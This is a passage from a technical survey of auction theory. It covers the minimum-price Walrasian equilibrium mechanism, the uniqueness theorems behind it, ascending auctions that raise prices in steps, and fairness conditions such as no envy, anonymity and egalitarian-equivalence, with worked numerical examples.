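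In the example, the lowest market-clearing prices are 3 for A and 8 for B. At these prices, buyer 1 is indifferent between A and B and prefers either to nothing. Buyer 2 is indifferent between B and nothing. Buyer 3 wants only A, which brings a gain of 1. The only way to sell both objects and give each buyer one of their best options is to give B to buyer 1 and A to buyer 3.

| | Generalised VCG mechanism | Minimum-price equilibrium mechanism |
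|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | A for 4 (as good as receiving 6) | B for 8 (as good as receiving 7) |
| Buyer 2 | B for 7 (a gain of 1) | nothing |
| Buyer 3 | nothing | A for 3 (a gain of 1) |
| Seller's revenue | 11 | 11 |

Buyer 2 is worse off under the new mechanism. For the switch to be an improvement for everyone, the seller would have to compensate buyer 2, as in the trade described above.

With quasilinear buyers, the two mechanisms always give the same result. In the three-buyer example that introduced the VCG formula, the VCG payments of 6 for A and 4 for B were also the lowest market-clearing prices.

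### A test for the lowest prices

Counting buyers is enough to check whether prices clear the market and whether they are the lowest that do. A set of objects is *overdemanded* if more buyers demand only objects in the set than there are objects in it. Some of those buyers cannot get an object they demand. A set of objects with positive prices is *underdemanded* if fewer buyers demand something in it than there are objects in it. At least one object will then remain unsold at a positive price. Such a set is *weakly underdemanded* if the number of buyers who demand something in it is at most the number of objects in it.

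Prices clear the market exactly when no set of objects is overdemanded or underdemanded. They are the lowest market-clearing prices exactly when no set is overdemanded or even weakly underdemanded. At prices of 3 and 8, buyers 1 and 3 demand A, buyers 1 and 2 demand B, and all three demand at least one of them. Each count is one more than the number of objects in the set, so no set is weakly underdemanded. No set is overdemanded either, because only buyer 3 insists on A, nobody insists on B, and only buyers 1 and 3 insist on one of the two.

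The test also shows which prices can fall. The highest market-clearing prices in the example are 4 for A and 9 for B. Only buyer 1 demands B at those prices, so B is weakly underdemanded and its price can fall to 8, where buyer 2 also starts to demand it. Only buyer 3 now demands A, so its price can fall to 3, where buyer 1 also starts to demand it.

Mishra and Talman proved both parts of the test for quasilinear buyers in 2010. To prove the part about the lowest prices, they lower all the prices in a weakly underdemanded set by the same small amount. This does not change how quasilinear buyers rank the objects in the set, but it can change the ranking when there are income effects. For example, Buyer 1 is indifferent between A at 10 and B at 13, but would prefer B if both prices fell by 6. Morimoto and Serizawa found a different proof that covers all classical preferences, and the rest of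 their theory depends on it.

The test implies that a chain of indifferent buyers links every object with a positive price to an option that costs nothing. Here, buyer 2 is indifferent between buying nothing and buying B at 8, and buyer 1 is indifferent between B at 8 and A at 3. These two comparisons fix both prices. The second comes from the bottom row of buyer 1's table, which the generalised VCG mechanism does not use. The top row would give A a price of 8 − 3 = 5, which is more than buyer 3 would pay.

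### Why the lowest prices are strategy-proof and the highest are not

A mechanism that charged the highest market-clearing prices would also be efficient, but buyers could gain by understating their willingness to pay. For example, buyer 3 would pay its full value of 4 for A, but could report a value of 3.5 and still win A, paying only 3.5. With a single object, the highest market-clearing price is the winner's own willingness to pay, so the mechanism becomes a first-price auction.

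At the lowest prices, other buyers' preferences determine what each winner pays. Buyer 1 pays 8 for B because of what buyer 2 would pay for it, and buyer 3 pays 3 for A because of the preferences of buyers 1 and 2. A buyer's report can still affect the prices of objects that go to someone else. For example, buyer 1 could not have bought A at 3, because if buyer 1 had won A with a different report, buyer 3 would still have been competing for it and its price would have risen to 4. Buyer 1's choice is between A at 4 and B at 8, as under the generalised VCG mechanism, but the minimum-price equilibrium mechanism gives buyer 1 the better of the two.

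Demange and Gale proved that the mechanism is strategy-proof, and Morimoto and Serizawa give a direct proof based on the test for the lowest prices. Suppose a buyer gains by lying and gets object x. The buyer could have had x at its price under truthful reporting, so the lie must have lowered that price.

1. At the truthful prices, x is not weakly underdemanded, so at least one other buyer also demanded it.
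2. That buyer now sees x at a lower price but does not get it, and so must be getting something better than before. This can only be another object, y, whose price has also fallen.
3. At the truthful prices, at least three buyers demanded x or y. The third must now also be getting an object whose price has fallen, and so on.

Each step adds one more buyer and one more object that had a positive price under truthful reporting. More buyers demanded such objects than there are objects of this kind, so none is left for the last buyer. The lie therefore cannot have made the buyer who told it better off. The same argument works when several buyers lie together, so no group can make every member better off by coordinating its reports.

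Miyake showed in 1998 that no other mechanism that always charges market-clearing prices is strategy-proof. Robles, Núñez and Robles (2024), in *Monotonic transformation of preferences and Walrasian equilibrium in allocation problems*, show that simple lies are enough to exploit any of the others. Some buyer can gain by making the option of getting nothing look more acceptable than it is, as buyer 3 did above, and some buyer can gain by pretending that only one of the objects interests them. Sellers who want to charge market-clearing prices therefore cannot defend another choice of prices by arguing that manipulating it takes unusual skill.

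### Morimoto and Serizawa's uniqueness theorem

Morimoto and Serizawa show that, if there are more buyers than objects and the domain contains all classical preferences, the minimum-price equilibrium mechanism is the only one that is strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational and gives no subsidy to losers. Charging market-clearing prices is a strong requirement that a seller might prefer to avoid, but a seller who wants all four properties cannot avoid it under these conditions.

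Dropping any one of the four conditions allows other mechanisms. Charging the highest market-clearing prices violates only strategy-proofness, and never selling anything violates only efficiency. As with identical objects, individual rationality rules out positive fixed entry fees, and the ban on subsidies for losers rules out negative ones.

Morimoto and Serizawa compare the proof to solving simultaneous equations, because the assignment and the payments depend on each other. They take an arbitrary mechanism with the four properties and narrow down its possible outcomes until only one is left.

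With m objects, whoever gets one must pay at least the (m+1)-th highest willingness to pay for it at zero payment. If a winner paid less, we could replace that winner with a quasilinear buyer who values every object at slightly less than the (m+1)-th highest willingness to pay for it, but still values the winner's object at more than the winner paid. Strategy-proofness implies that the replacement also gets an object, since it could otherwise gain by imitating the original winner. At least m other buyers would pay more for that object than the replacement would, and only m − 1 objects remain for them, so one of them has nothing and could buy the object from the replacement with a gain for both.

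**No buyer is worse off than at the lowest market-clearing prices.** Sakai and Serizawa (2021), in *A Characterization of Minimum Price Walrasian Rule in Object Allocation Problem*, give a short proof of this step. Suppose that a buyer would get object x at price p under the minimum-price equilibrium mechanism but is worse off under the mechanism in question. They replace this buyer with a quasilinear one who would pay slightly more than p for x and almost nothing for anything else. The replacement cannot get x, because individual rationality would keep the payment from being more than slightly above p, and the original buyer would then gain by imitating the replacement. Efficiency therefore requires that another buyer gets x and pays more than p, since otherwise the replacement could buy x from that buyer. The buyer who gets x is also worse off than at the lowest market-clearing prices,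 where x was available at p. If that buyer is replaced in the same way, yet another buyer must be paying more than the lowest market-clearing price for one of the objects. Each replacement requires a new buyer, which is impossible because there are finitely many.

**No winner pays less than the lowest market-clearing price.** Morimoto and Serizawa begin with imaginary buyers, each indifferent between getting nothing for free and getting any object at its lowest market-clearing price. The (m+1)-th highest willingness to pay for each object then equals that price, so the minimum payment from the first step applies. They then replace the imaginary buyers with the real ones, one at a time. If a real buyer got an object for less than its lowest market-clearing price, the imaginary buyer they replaced would have gained by reporting the real buyer's preferences, which would violate strategy-proofness.

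Nobody else can get a bargain either, because the outcome would then be inefficient. A chain of indifferent buyers would link the cheap object to a buyer with nothing, and each buyer in the chain could take the next one's object at its market price and be just as well off. The buyer at the end would have to give up the bargain, but the proof ensures that this buyer would do so for a small enough sum that revenue still rises.

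Once all the real preferences are restored, every winner pays the lowest market-clearing price for their object. No buyer is worse off than at those prices, so each has an option they demand.

Much of this argument depends on the domain being large. The proof replaces real buyers with imaginary ones who have specially chosen preferences, and a seller who could rule out such preferences in advance might have other mechanisms to choose from. For the same reason, the theorem does not imply the earlier result for identical objects, which holds on a smaller domain.

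Robles and colleagues leave open whether the uniqueness theorem would still hold if strategy-proofness were replaced with the weaker requirement that no buyer can gain by pretending to want only one object.

### Smaller domains, spare objects and reserve prices

Economists have extended the theorem in three directions, one of which is to smaller domains of preferences. In 2018, Zhou and Serizawa proved a similar result for buyers who rank tiers of objects the same way. For example, home buyers might all prefer a higher floor to a lower one at the same price. This shared ranking rules out many preferences, but the minimum-price equilibrium mechanism is still the only acceptable one.

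Morimoto and Serizawa could not settle whether their theorem needs more buyers than objects. It does if only losers are barred from receiving subsidies, because that ban has no effect when there is an object for every buyer. A seller could then pay every buyer 1 for taking part and charge the lowest market-clearing prices, which would satisfy all four properties. Sakai and Serizawa therefore use the stronger condition that nobody ever receives a subsidy. They prove that, for any number of buyers and objects, the minimum-price equilibrium mechanism is the only one that satisfies this condition and the other three properties. When buyers outnumber objects, the two versions are equivalent, because the minimum payment in the first step of the proof is always positive.

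The third direction allows the seller to benefit from keeping an object. Wakabayashi, Sakai and Serizawa (2022) prove in *A Characterization of the Minimum Price Walrasian Rule with Reserve Prices* that only one mechanism is then efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational and gives no subsidies. It charges the lowest market-clearing prices subject to a reserve price for each object equal to the seller's benefit from keeping it. The published version covers any number of buyers and objects.

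In the example, suppose A is worth 5 to the seller. The price of A cannot fall below 5, buyer 3 will not pay that much, and buyer 1 prefers B at 8 to A at 5. The seller therefore keeps A and sells B to buyer 1 for 8. If A were worth only 3.5 to the seller, buyer 3 would buy it for 3.5 and buyer 1 would still pay 8 for B. The theorem does not justify setting reserve prices above the seller's own value to increase revenue. A seller who gets nothing from keeping A but demands 5 for it would leave A unsold, although buyer 3 would pay 4.

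### Reaching the lowest prices with an ascending auction

An ascending auction needs much less information from buyers than the minimum-price equilibrium mechanism, which seems to require their complete preferences, including how they would compare objects at prices that never arise. All prices start at zero, and at each moment the buyers state which options they demand at the current prices. If any set of objects is overdemanded, the auctioneer picks an overdemanded set that contains no smaller overdemanded set and raises the prices of the objects in it. The auction stops when no set is overdemanded. Morimoto and Serizawa prove that if prices move continuously and never rise more slowly than some fixed speed, the auction reaches the lowest market-clearing prices in finite time.

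To follow the auction in the example, suppose that B is also worth 5 more than A to buyer 1 at all prices below those in the bottom row of the table.

1. At zero prices, buyers 1 and 2 both want B and buyer 3 wants A. The auctioneer raises the price of B alone.
2. When B reaches 5, buyer 1 becomes indifferent between B and a free A. Three buyers now want the two objects and nobody is content with nothing, so the auctioneer raises both prices at the same speed.
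3. When A reaches 3 and B reaches 8, buyer 2 becomes indifferent between B and nothing. No set is overdemanded any longer, and the auction stops.

Morimoto and Serizawa conclude that their theorem supports the simultaneous ascending auctions that many governments use to sell spectrum licences. In such an auction, bidding on every licence stays open until nobody makes a new bid on any of them. The British government limited each bidder to one licence in its 2000 auction, as in their model. But the argument relies on prices rising smoothly, which Zhou and Serizawa show is a serious restriction.

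Even the smooth auction may not be well defined. In one of Zhou and Serizawa's examples, one buyer wants mainly A, another wants mainly B, and a third is indifferent whenever B costs exactly twice as much as A. At zero prices, the third buyer would take either object, so both prices should rise. If they rise at the same speed, B immediately costs less than twice as much as A, and the third buyer wants only B. The price of B alone should then rise, but as soon as it reaches twice the price of A, the third buyer would take either object again. The buyer would have to switch back and forth with no time between switches, so no price path satisfies the rule. An auctioneer who knew about the indifference could raise B's price twice as fast as A's, but the auction is meant to make such knowledge unnecessary. Morimoto and Serizawa's result shows where the auction ends if a price path exists, but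 it does not guarantee that one does.

### When prices rise in steps

Real auctions raise prices in steps. Demange, Gale and Sotomayor described two such auctions in 1986. One works like the smooth auction, except that the auctioneer raises the prices of an overdemanded set one step at a time. If buyers are quasilinear and every value is a whole number of steps, this auction finds the lowest market-clearing prices.

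Zhou and Serizawa show that tiny deviations from whole numbers can ruin this auction, even when all buyers are quasilinear. Following their construction, take a step of 1 and two buyers with these values:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 100.1 | 100.2 |
| Buyer 2 | 100.1 | 100.4 |

The lowest market-clearing prices are 0 for A and 0.1 for B, at which buyer 1 would take A and buyer 2 would take B. In the auction, both buyers initially want B, so its price rises to 1. B is worth less than 1 more than A to each buyer, so both switch to A, and its price also rises to 1. Both then return to B, and the prices keep rising in turn until both reach 101, when both buyers drop out and nothing is sold.

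Buyer 2 could have prevented this by swapping the two reported values. The buyers would then have wanted different objects from the start, and buyer 2 would have got A for free. The gain of 100.1 from this lie is about as large as the value of the object.

For any given set of rational values, some smaller step avoids the problem. If some values are irrational, there may be no such step. Zhou and Serizawa construct an example with three buyers and three objects in which the auction goes far above the lowest market-clearing prices, whatever the step.

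Demange and colleagues' other auction is less sensitive to the exact values. The auctioneer calls buyers one at a time. A buyer can claim an unclaimed object at its starting price, take an object from its current holder by bidding one step more, or drop out. Buyers who lose their object return to the queue. With quasilinear buyers, each object's final price differs from its lowest market-clearing price by at most the step times the number of buyers or objects, whichever is smaller.

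With income effects, no such bound exists. In another of Zhou and Serizawa's examples, the step is 1. Buyers 1 and 3 are quasilinear. Buyer 1 values A at 100 and B at 300, and buyer 3 values A at 0.5 and B at 0.6. Buyer 2 prefers a free A to B at a price of 1, but is indifferent between A at a price of 0.5 and B at a price of 200.

- The lowest market-clearing prices are 0.5 for A and 200 for B. Buyer 3 would pay up to 0.5 for A, and at that price buyer 2 would pay up to 200 for B.
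- In the auction, buyer 1 claims B for nothing and buyer 2 claims A for nothing. Buyer 3 would have to bid 1 for either object, which is too much, and drops out. The auction ends with no revenue at all.

The step is too large for buyer 3 to raise the price of A to 0.5, so buyer 2 never switches to B and buyer 1 never has to compete for B.

The opposite error is also possible. In an example where the lowest market-clearing prices are 0.5 for A and 99.1 for B, three buyers bid B up to 99. The next bid would have to be 100, which is more than either buyer without B would pay, so both turn to A and bid it up to 98. One of them could have avoided this by pretending from the start to care little about B, claiming A for free early on and leaving the other two to compete for B.

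The example with no revenue requires a very unusual preference. An extra 0.5 on the price of A makes buyer 2 willing to pay about 200 more for B, so money spent on A must matter hundreds of times as much to buyer 2 as money spent on B. If a buyer simply borrows at 25% interest, an extra 0.5 on the price of A would raise the most they would pay for B instead by at most 0.625. Zhou and Serizawa's result rules out a single bound that works for all classical preferences, but a seller who knows that income effects are moderate may face much smaller errors.

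The auction also has two advantages that hold even with income effects. No buyer would prefer to switch to another object at one step above its final price, so the outcome is always approximately efficient when the step is small. For any fixed set of preferences, the final prices approach the lowest market-clearing prices as the step shrinks to zero. Zhou and Serizawa therefore recommend this auction and its variants, with carefully chosen steps. However, the seller must choose the step before learning the buyers' preferences, and spectrum auctioneers use large steps so that the sale ends in a reasonable time.

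## Uniqueness from equal treatment instead of efficiency

Kazumura and colleagues proved in 2026 that only the minimum-price equilibrium mechanism is strategy-proof and individually rational, treats equals equally, wastes no object and never pays a subsidy. Their result applies when the objects differ, each buyer gets at most one, there are more buyers than objects, and the domain consists of all classical preferences. Morimoto and Serizawa had derived the same mechanism in this setting from efficiency, which Kazumura and colleagues replaced with equal treatment of equals and no wastage.

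Among strategy-proof, individually rational mechanisms that pay no subsidy, the efficient ones are exactly those that treat equals equally and waste nothing. The minimum-price equilibrium mechanism is efficient, so a seller who insists on these five conditions gets efficiency as well, even though the two that replace it look weak. No wastage allows the seller to give an object to the buyer who wants it least, and equal treatment restricts nothing at a profile where all preferences differ.

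Dropping any one of the five conditions lets in other mechanisms, and Kazumura and colleagues give an example for each.

| Condition dropped | A mechanism that meets the other four |
|---|---|
| Strategy-proofness | Charge the highest market-clearing prices |
| Individual rationality | Charge the lowest market-clearing prices plus the same fixed participation fee for everyone |
| No subsidy | Charge the lowest market-clearing prices and pay everyone the same fixed amount for taking part |
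| No wastage | Sell nothing and charge nothing |
| Equal treatment of equals | Let one favoured buyer pick any object for free, then sell the rest to the other buyers at the lowest market-clearing prices |

The last mechanism can be inefficient. In the three-buyer example of the previous section, suppose buyer 2 picks first. Buyer 2 takes B for free, and buyer 1 outbids buyer 3 for A and pays 4. But buyer 1 would be just as happy paying 9 for B, buyer 3 would pay 4 for A, and buyer 2 would give up B for 8. These trades would raise the seller's revenue from 4 to 9 + 4 − 8 = 5 and leave every buyer equally well off.

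### No buyer does worse than at the lowest prices

The first half of the proof uses a result from Kazumura and colleagues' 2020 work that any mechanism with the five properties leaves each buyer at least as well off as the minimum-price equilibrium mechanism would.

The replacement argument from the efficiency-based theorem also works here, with equal treatment and no wastage in place of efficiency. Suppose that buyer 1 would get A for 6 at the lowest market-clearing prices, but that the mechanism leaves buyer 1 worse off than this. Replace buyer 1 with a quasilinear buyer who values A at slightly more than 6, say 6.1, and everything else at almost nothing. The new buyer cannot get A, because they would pay at most 6.1 for it, and buyer 1 would then gain by imitating them.

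By no wastage, somebody else gets A. Suppose this other buyer pays 6 or less, and put a second copy of the replacement in their place. The second copy could get the same deal by imitating the buyer it replaced, so it must gain at least 0.1. Equal treatment requires the first copy to gain just as much. But only one of them can have A, and nothing else is worth that much to either. So the other buyer must pay more than 6 for A, and is also worse off than at the lowest market-clearing prices. The replacements continue, as in the earlier proof, until no buyers are left.

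This half of the proof works without income effects, since all the imaginary buyers are quasilinear. It implies that nobody pays more than the lowest market-clearing price for the object they receive. The second half has to show that nobody pays less either. Every buyer then has an option they demand at those prices, and the mechanism is the minimum-price equilibrium mechanism.

With a single object, that takes one step. Suppose that the winner pays 5 although a loser would pay 7. If a copy of the loser replaces the winner, the copy must do at least as well as it would by winning at 5, so it gains, and the original loser must gain equally. Both would then need the object, which is impossible. Sakai proved the theorem for one object in 2013. With two objects, the same step yields no contradiction, because the copy and the original can each have one.

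### Why nobody gets a discount

Kazumura and colleagues explain the second half with three buyers and two objects, A and B. Suppose that each buyer, starting with no object and no payment, would pay 10 for either object. Both lowest market-clearing prices are then 10, but suppose the mechanism sells A to buyer 1 for 6. If the buyers were quasilinear, they would all have the same preference. One of them gets nothing, so by equal treatment none of them could gain, and the discount would be impossible. With income effects, all three buyers can be willing to pay 10 and still have different preferences, because they may rank the outcomes differently at other payments. If they do, equal treatment doesn't apply at this profile, and the proof must construct another profile where it does.

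**First replacement.** Put in buyer 1's place a buyer who finds the outcomes in each row of this table equally good:

| Having nothing and | Having A and | Having B and |
|---|---|---|
| paying 0 | paying 6.5 | paying 12 |
| receiving 2 | paying 6 | receiving 1 |

According to the bottom row, this buyer would not exchange A at 6 for B even if B were free. The buyer could get A at 6 by imitating buyer 1, and without a subsidy, getting B or getting nothing would be worse. So the buyer gets A. The buyer pays 6 for it, because at any other price one of the two buyers would gain by imitating the other.

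By no wastage, one of the other two buyers gets B, say buyer 2 for 7. We then replace buyer 2 in the same way, with the objects reversed. The new buyer would not exchange B at 7 for a free A, but would pay up to 12 for A and only 7.5 for B if the alternative were to get no object and pay nothing. As before, the new buyer also gets B for 7.

**The discount remains.** Both lowest market-clearing prices are still 10. The buyer from the table prefers B at 10 to nothing, so the welfare bound guarantees them an outcome they prefer to nothing. The other new buyer has B, so the buyer from the table must get A. Individual rationality limits their payment to 6.5.

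Buyer 3 is still the original buyer and would pay 10 for A. Suppose a copy of buyer 3 replaces the buyer from the table. The copy could get A for at most 6.5 by imitating the buyer it replaced, so it must also gain when it reports truthfully. Without a subsidy, it can gain only by getting an object. Equal treatment gives buyer 3 the same gain and therefore the other object, so the remaining buyer gets nothing. But the lowest market-clearing prices are still 10, and the remaining buyer prefers A at 10 to nothing, which contradicts the welfare bound.

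The two replacements require income effects. In the top row of the table, B is worth 5.5 more than A, while in the bottom row A is worth 7 more than B. A quasilinear buyer would have the same difference in both rows. The proof needs the bottom row so that the buyer keeps the bargain. It needs the top row both to keep A's price low and to make the bound protect the buyer when prices are 10. Such a preference also violates the assumption that objects are normal goods, because this buyer would pay 12 for B without a gift but only 1 after a gift of 2.

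With m objects arranged in a circle, the proof replaces m buyers with new ones, each attached to one object but most eager for the next when the alternative is nothing. The hard part is finding a remaining original buyer who would rather have one of the new buyers' deals than nothing. In the example, all three buyers prefer A at 6 to nothing, so one such buyer remains after two are replaced. In general, though, the discount might tempt only buyers who already have another object.

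Ten of the proof's eleven steps deal with this problem. In them, Kazumura and colleagues track the objects that a replaced buyer obtained for less than the current lowest market-clearing price. By counting which buyers demand which objects, they show that at least one such object remains as the replacements proceed, and that eventually an original buyer demands one at its lowest market-clearing price. That buyer would like it even more at the lower price. Kazumura and colleagues call the proof "tedious and long" and say they have no intuition to explain the result.

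### Discounts that survive with normal goods

The theorem fails if the seller can rule out negative income effects. In 2020, Kazumura and colleagues constructed a family of mechanisms that give discounts and still have all five properties. In their example, which has four buyers and two objects, the mechanism works like the minimum-price equilibrium mechanism, except that a buyer gets a discount when the other three report a particular combination of preferences.

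The three preferences in the combination must be different, but each buyer is indifferent among getting nothing and paying nothing, buying A at 10 and buying B at 10. Each is also indifferent between buying A at 8 and buying B at 8. The buyers could differ, for example, in how large a gift of money, without an object, would be as good as buying either object at 8. The gift could be 3 for the first buyer, 4 for the second and 5 for the third. For a quasilinear buyer it would always be 2, so only one quasilinear preference fits the description and a combination of three is impossible.

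When the other three buyers report this combination, the lowest market-clearing price of each object is 10, but the fourth buyer may buy either object for 8. The others are content to buy what remains at 10 or to get nothing. If the fourth buyer has the same preference as one of the three, then for each of these two identical buyers the other three reports form this combination, so both can buy at 8. They like the two objects equally at that price and each can have one, so equal treatment holds.

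The allocation can be inefficient. For example, a quasilinear fourth buyer who values A at 9 and B at 1 would buy A for 8, although another buyer who gets nothing would pay 10 for it.

The same discount would break strategy-proofness on the domain of all classical preferences. Suppose the fourth buyer would pay up to 8.5 for A or 12 for B rather than get nothing, but prefers A when both cost 8. At prices of 10, this buyer wants B. The discount makes the buyer switch to A, and one of the other three then gets B for 10. Now replace that person with a quasilinear buyer who values B at 15 and A at 1. If the new buyer reports honestly, the combination is incomplete and B costs 12, because the fourth buyer would pay that much. By pretending to have the preference that completes the combination, the new buyer gets B for 10.

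With normal goods, a buyer who prefers object B when both objects cost 10 still prefers it when both cost 8, so the discount doesn't cause a switch that anyone could exploit.

### Quasilinear buyers and identical objects

Tierney showed in 2016 that uniqueness also fails for quasilinear buyers, by giving another mechanism with the five properties. Kazumura and colleagues report that several mechanisms have these properties when the objects are identical, whether or not the buyers are quasilinear. They credit this result to Adachi's *Equity and the Vickrey allocation rule on general preference domains* (2014). Neither result contradicts the theorem, because both concern a smaller domain than the one the theorem covers.

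Adachi also found that requiring continuity of welfare restores uniqueness for identical objects. Continuity of welfare means roughly that a tiny change in reports never causes a jump in how well off a buyer is. The generalised VCG mechanism is the only one that satisfies this condition together with strategy-proofness, a fairness condition for buyers with the same preference, and one further condition. Tierney used continuity similarly for quasilinear buyers and different objects.

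The discounts for normal goods also violate continuity, because they disappear as soon as one of the three reports departs slightly from the combination. The seller has no practical reason to offer a discount that depends on such a coincidence, so the known exceptions are not attractive alternatives.

### Anonymity and no envy

Stronger fairness conditions give uniqueness in more environments. The strongest of the usual ones is *no envy*, under which no buyer prefers another buyer's object and payment to their own. Svensson proved in 1983 that no envy and no wastage together imply efficiency, regardless of buyers' incentives to lie. Morimoto and Serizawa explain that the two conditions are almost equivalent to market-clearing prices. If the price of each object is what its owner pays, no envy implies that each buyer demands their own object at these prices. Individual rationality and no subsidy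 ensure that those without an object pay zero.

No envy implies equal treatment, so for different objects the welfare bound excludes all market-clearing prices except the lowest. This argument also holds for quasilinear buyers and for normal goods. The discounts in the previous example violate no envy, because a buyer who has nothing and would pay 10 for A envies the one who bought it for 8.

*Anonymity in welfare* requires that if two buyers swap their reports, they also swap how well off they are. A buyer who did not yet know their own identity or preferences would have no reason to object to such a mechanism. *Characterizing Vickrey allocation rule by anonymity* (Ashlagi and Serizawa, 2011) shows that, for identical objects and quasilinear buyers, only the VCG mechanism satisfies this condition together with strategy-proofness, individual rationality, no wastage and no subsidy. The paper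 defines the condition in terms of welfare because no mechanism could always swap the objects and payments. If two buyers with the same report compete for one object, swapping their reports changes nothing, so the same buyer still gets the object.

Anonymity includes equal treatment but requires more, as a step in the proof shows. Suppose that buyer 1 has a value of 10 and loses, while buyer 2 has a value of 7. Buyer 1 would still lose by reporting 7 instead. Equal treatment would then allow buyer 2 to win at a price of exactly 7, since neither buyer would gain. But if buyer 2's value were 10 and buyer 1's report stayed at 7, buyer 2 would still win at 7 and would gain 3. This is the original profile with the two reports swapped, and in the original the buyer with a value of 10 gained nothing. Anonymity therefore requires buyer 2 to lose when both report 7.

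By a similar argument, if a winner with a value below 7 raises their report to 7, everyone who reports 7 must win. Ashlagi and Serizawa let 7 be the m-th highest value when there are m objects, and assume that the outcome is inefficient. They can then alternate between lowering an excluded buyer's report to 7 and raising an undeserving winner's report to 7. Each change adds another buyer who reports 7, until more than m buyers would have to win.

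Ashlagi and Serizawa conjectured that anonymity would also be enough when the objects differ. According to Kazumura and colleagues, Tierney's 2016 mechanism for quasilinear buyers is anonymous, so the conjecture is false even with one object per buyer. Tierney's mechanism must also be inefficient at some profile, because otherwise, by Holmström's theorem, it would be the VCG mechanism. The discounts for normal goods are also anonymous, because they depend on which preferences the other buyers report, not on who reports them.

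Together with strategy-proofness, individual rationality, no wastage and no subsidy, the three fairness conditions leave the following numbers of mechanisms when there are more buyers than objects and each buyer gets at most one:

| Environment | Equal treatment | Anonymity | No envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | one | one | one |
| Identical objects, quasilinear buyers | several | one | one |
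| Identical objects, income effects allowed | several | several | one |
| Different objects, quasilinear buyers | several | several | one |
| Different objects, no negative income effects | several | several | one |
| Different objects, all classical preferences | one | one | one |

Anonymity can also be shown to imply no envy by strengthening the incentive condition. Tierney (2022), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Matching with Transfers*, considers quasilinear buyers and requires that no two of them can both gain by lying together. With anonymity and continuity of welfare, this implies no envy, even if the seller may leave objects unsold. For buyers with income effects, Tierney proves a parallel result using ordinary strategy-proofness and a condition on pairs. If two buyers' preferences change so that their old outcomes compare more favourably with the alternatives, both must do at least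 as well as with the old outcomes. Tierney does not know whether continuity is essential for quasilinear buyers.

### Egalitarian-equivalence leaves most objects unsold

Pazner and Schmeidler proposed another notion of fairness, *egalitarian-equivalence*, in 1978. It requires that, at each preference profile, there is a single pair of an object (or nothing) and a payment that every buyer finds exactly as good as their own outcome. Two buyers with the same preference are then equally well off, so egalitarian-equivalence implies equal treatment of equals. Unlike no envy, it does not lead to market-clearing prices.

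With identical objects, a loser pays nothing, so the reference must be as good for every loser as getting no object and paying nothing. If the reference is no object at no charge, winners must pay their full willingness to pay, which gives them a reason to understate it. If the reference is an object at some price, every loser must be willing to pay exactly that price. Kurashita and Sakai prove that if a mechanism with this fairness property is also strategy-proof and individually rational and pays no subsidy, it can therefore sell objects only when the amounts buyers would pay are all equal from the (m+1)-th highest down. For example, if there are two objects and four buyers who would pay 10, 8, 7 and 7, the seller can sell both objects for 7 each. If the last buyer would pay only 3, the seller must keep both.

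Efficiency is possible when there is exactly one more buyer than there are objects, because losers cannot disagree when there is only one, but it is impossible with fewer objects. Kurashita and Sakai therefore try replacing strategy-proofness with Troyan and Morrill's *non-obvious manipulability*. This condition rules out a lie only if its best possible result is better than the best from telling the truth, or its worst possible result is better than the worst from telling the truth.

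Efficiency and egalitarian-equivalence still require winners to pay their own reported amounts at most profiles. Honest buyers then gain nothing, so a lower report would normally be an obvious improvement. The exception is a mechanism that gives the objects away when all the losing reports are zero. An honest buyer's best result is then a free object, which no lie can beat. Kurashita and Sakai acknowledge that this solution is fragile. It would do little to discourage underreporting when all buyers expect at least one losing bid to be positive.

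Different objects cause the same trouble. Shinozaki (2022), who studies egalitarian-equivalence without assuming that buyers are quasilinear, starts from a separate second-price auction for each object. Someone who wins several auctions keeps only their favourite deal, and the other objects go to nobody. In one example, four quasilinear buyers have these values:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
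| Buyer 1 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Buyer 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Buyers 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Buyer 1 wins A at 6 and B at 4, and keeps only A because it brings a gain of 4, compared with 3 from B. Buyer 2 wins C at 5. Nobody gets B, although buyers 3 and 4 have no object and would each have paid up to 1 for it.

Even this wasteful procedure can violate egalitarian-equivalence. Shinozaki prevents this by restricting which objects each buyer may keep, depending on the other buyers' reports. The resulting mechanisms are the only ones that are egalitarian-equivalent, strategy-proof and individually rational and give losers no subsidy. With three or more buyers, the restrictions leave almost no chance of winning anything, but with two buyers and one object they have no effect, and the outcome can be efficient.

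The 2026 theorem gives another reason for the waste when the domain includes all classical preferences. An egalitarian-equivalent mechanism that satisfied no wastage and the other three conditions would have to be the minimum-price equilibrium mechanism, which is not egalitarian-equivalent. In the earlier example where buyer 3 gains 1 from A at a price of 3 and buyer 2 gets nothing, no single outcome is exactly as good for each of them as their own. Buyer 2 is indifferent between getting nothing, A at 1 and B at 8, while buyer 3 is indifferent between A at 3 and a free B.

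Shinozaki notes that earlier work on quasilinear buyers found mechanisms that are both egalitarian-equivalent and efficient, but that work did not require individual rationality or rule out subsidies to losers. A public body that can charge or compensate everyone may therefore be able to use egalitarian-equivalence as its notion of fairness, but an auctioneer who depends on voluntary bidders is much less able to do so.

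### How demanding the domain is

The 2026 theorem assumes that a mechanism must handle every classical preference, however strange. Kazumura and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption seems demanding, but they consider it reasonable for a seller who knows nothing about the extent and nature of buyers' income effects and wants a mechanism that works whatever those effects are.

The reply is more convincing about the direction of income effects than about their size. Low-frequency spectrum licences are a plausible case of an inferior good, so a seller may hesitate to assume that all objects are normal. But the buyer in the proof is far more unusual. When the price of A falls from 6.5 to 6, the price at which this buyer would find B equally good goes from 5.5 above A's price to 7 below it, a change of 12.5 in the difference. If the buyer's only income effect came from borrowing at 25% interest,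 the difference would change by at most 0.125, a hundredth as much. A seller with even a rough idea of how bidders finance their purchases could rule out preferences like those in the proof.

The theorem does not cover the case where the seller excludes only such extreme cases. It is known to fail when the seller excludes all negative income effects, and Kazumura and colleagues leave open which mechanisms have the five properties on that domain or the quasilinear one. The theorem based on efficiency, by contrast, holds both for quasilinear buyers and for all classical preferences.

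A seller who does not accept the large domain may still choose the same mechanism. The welfare bound holds for quasilinear buyers and for normal goods, so on those domains any other mechanism with the five properties charges no winner more than the lowest market-clearing price. Choosing one of these could lower the seller's revenue but not raise it. The large domain matters for the stronger claim that equal treatment and no wastage force a seller to be efficient, even one who does not care about revenue.

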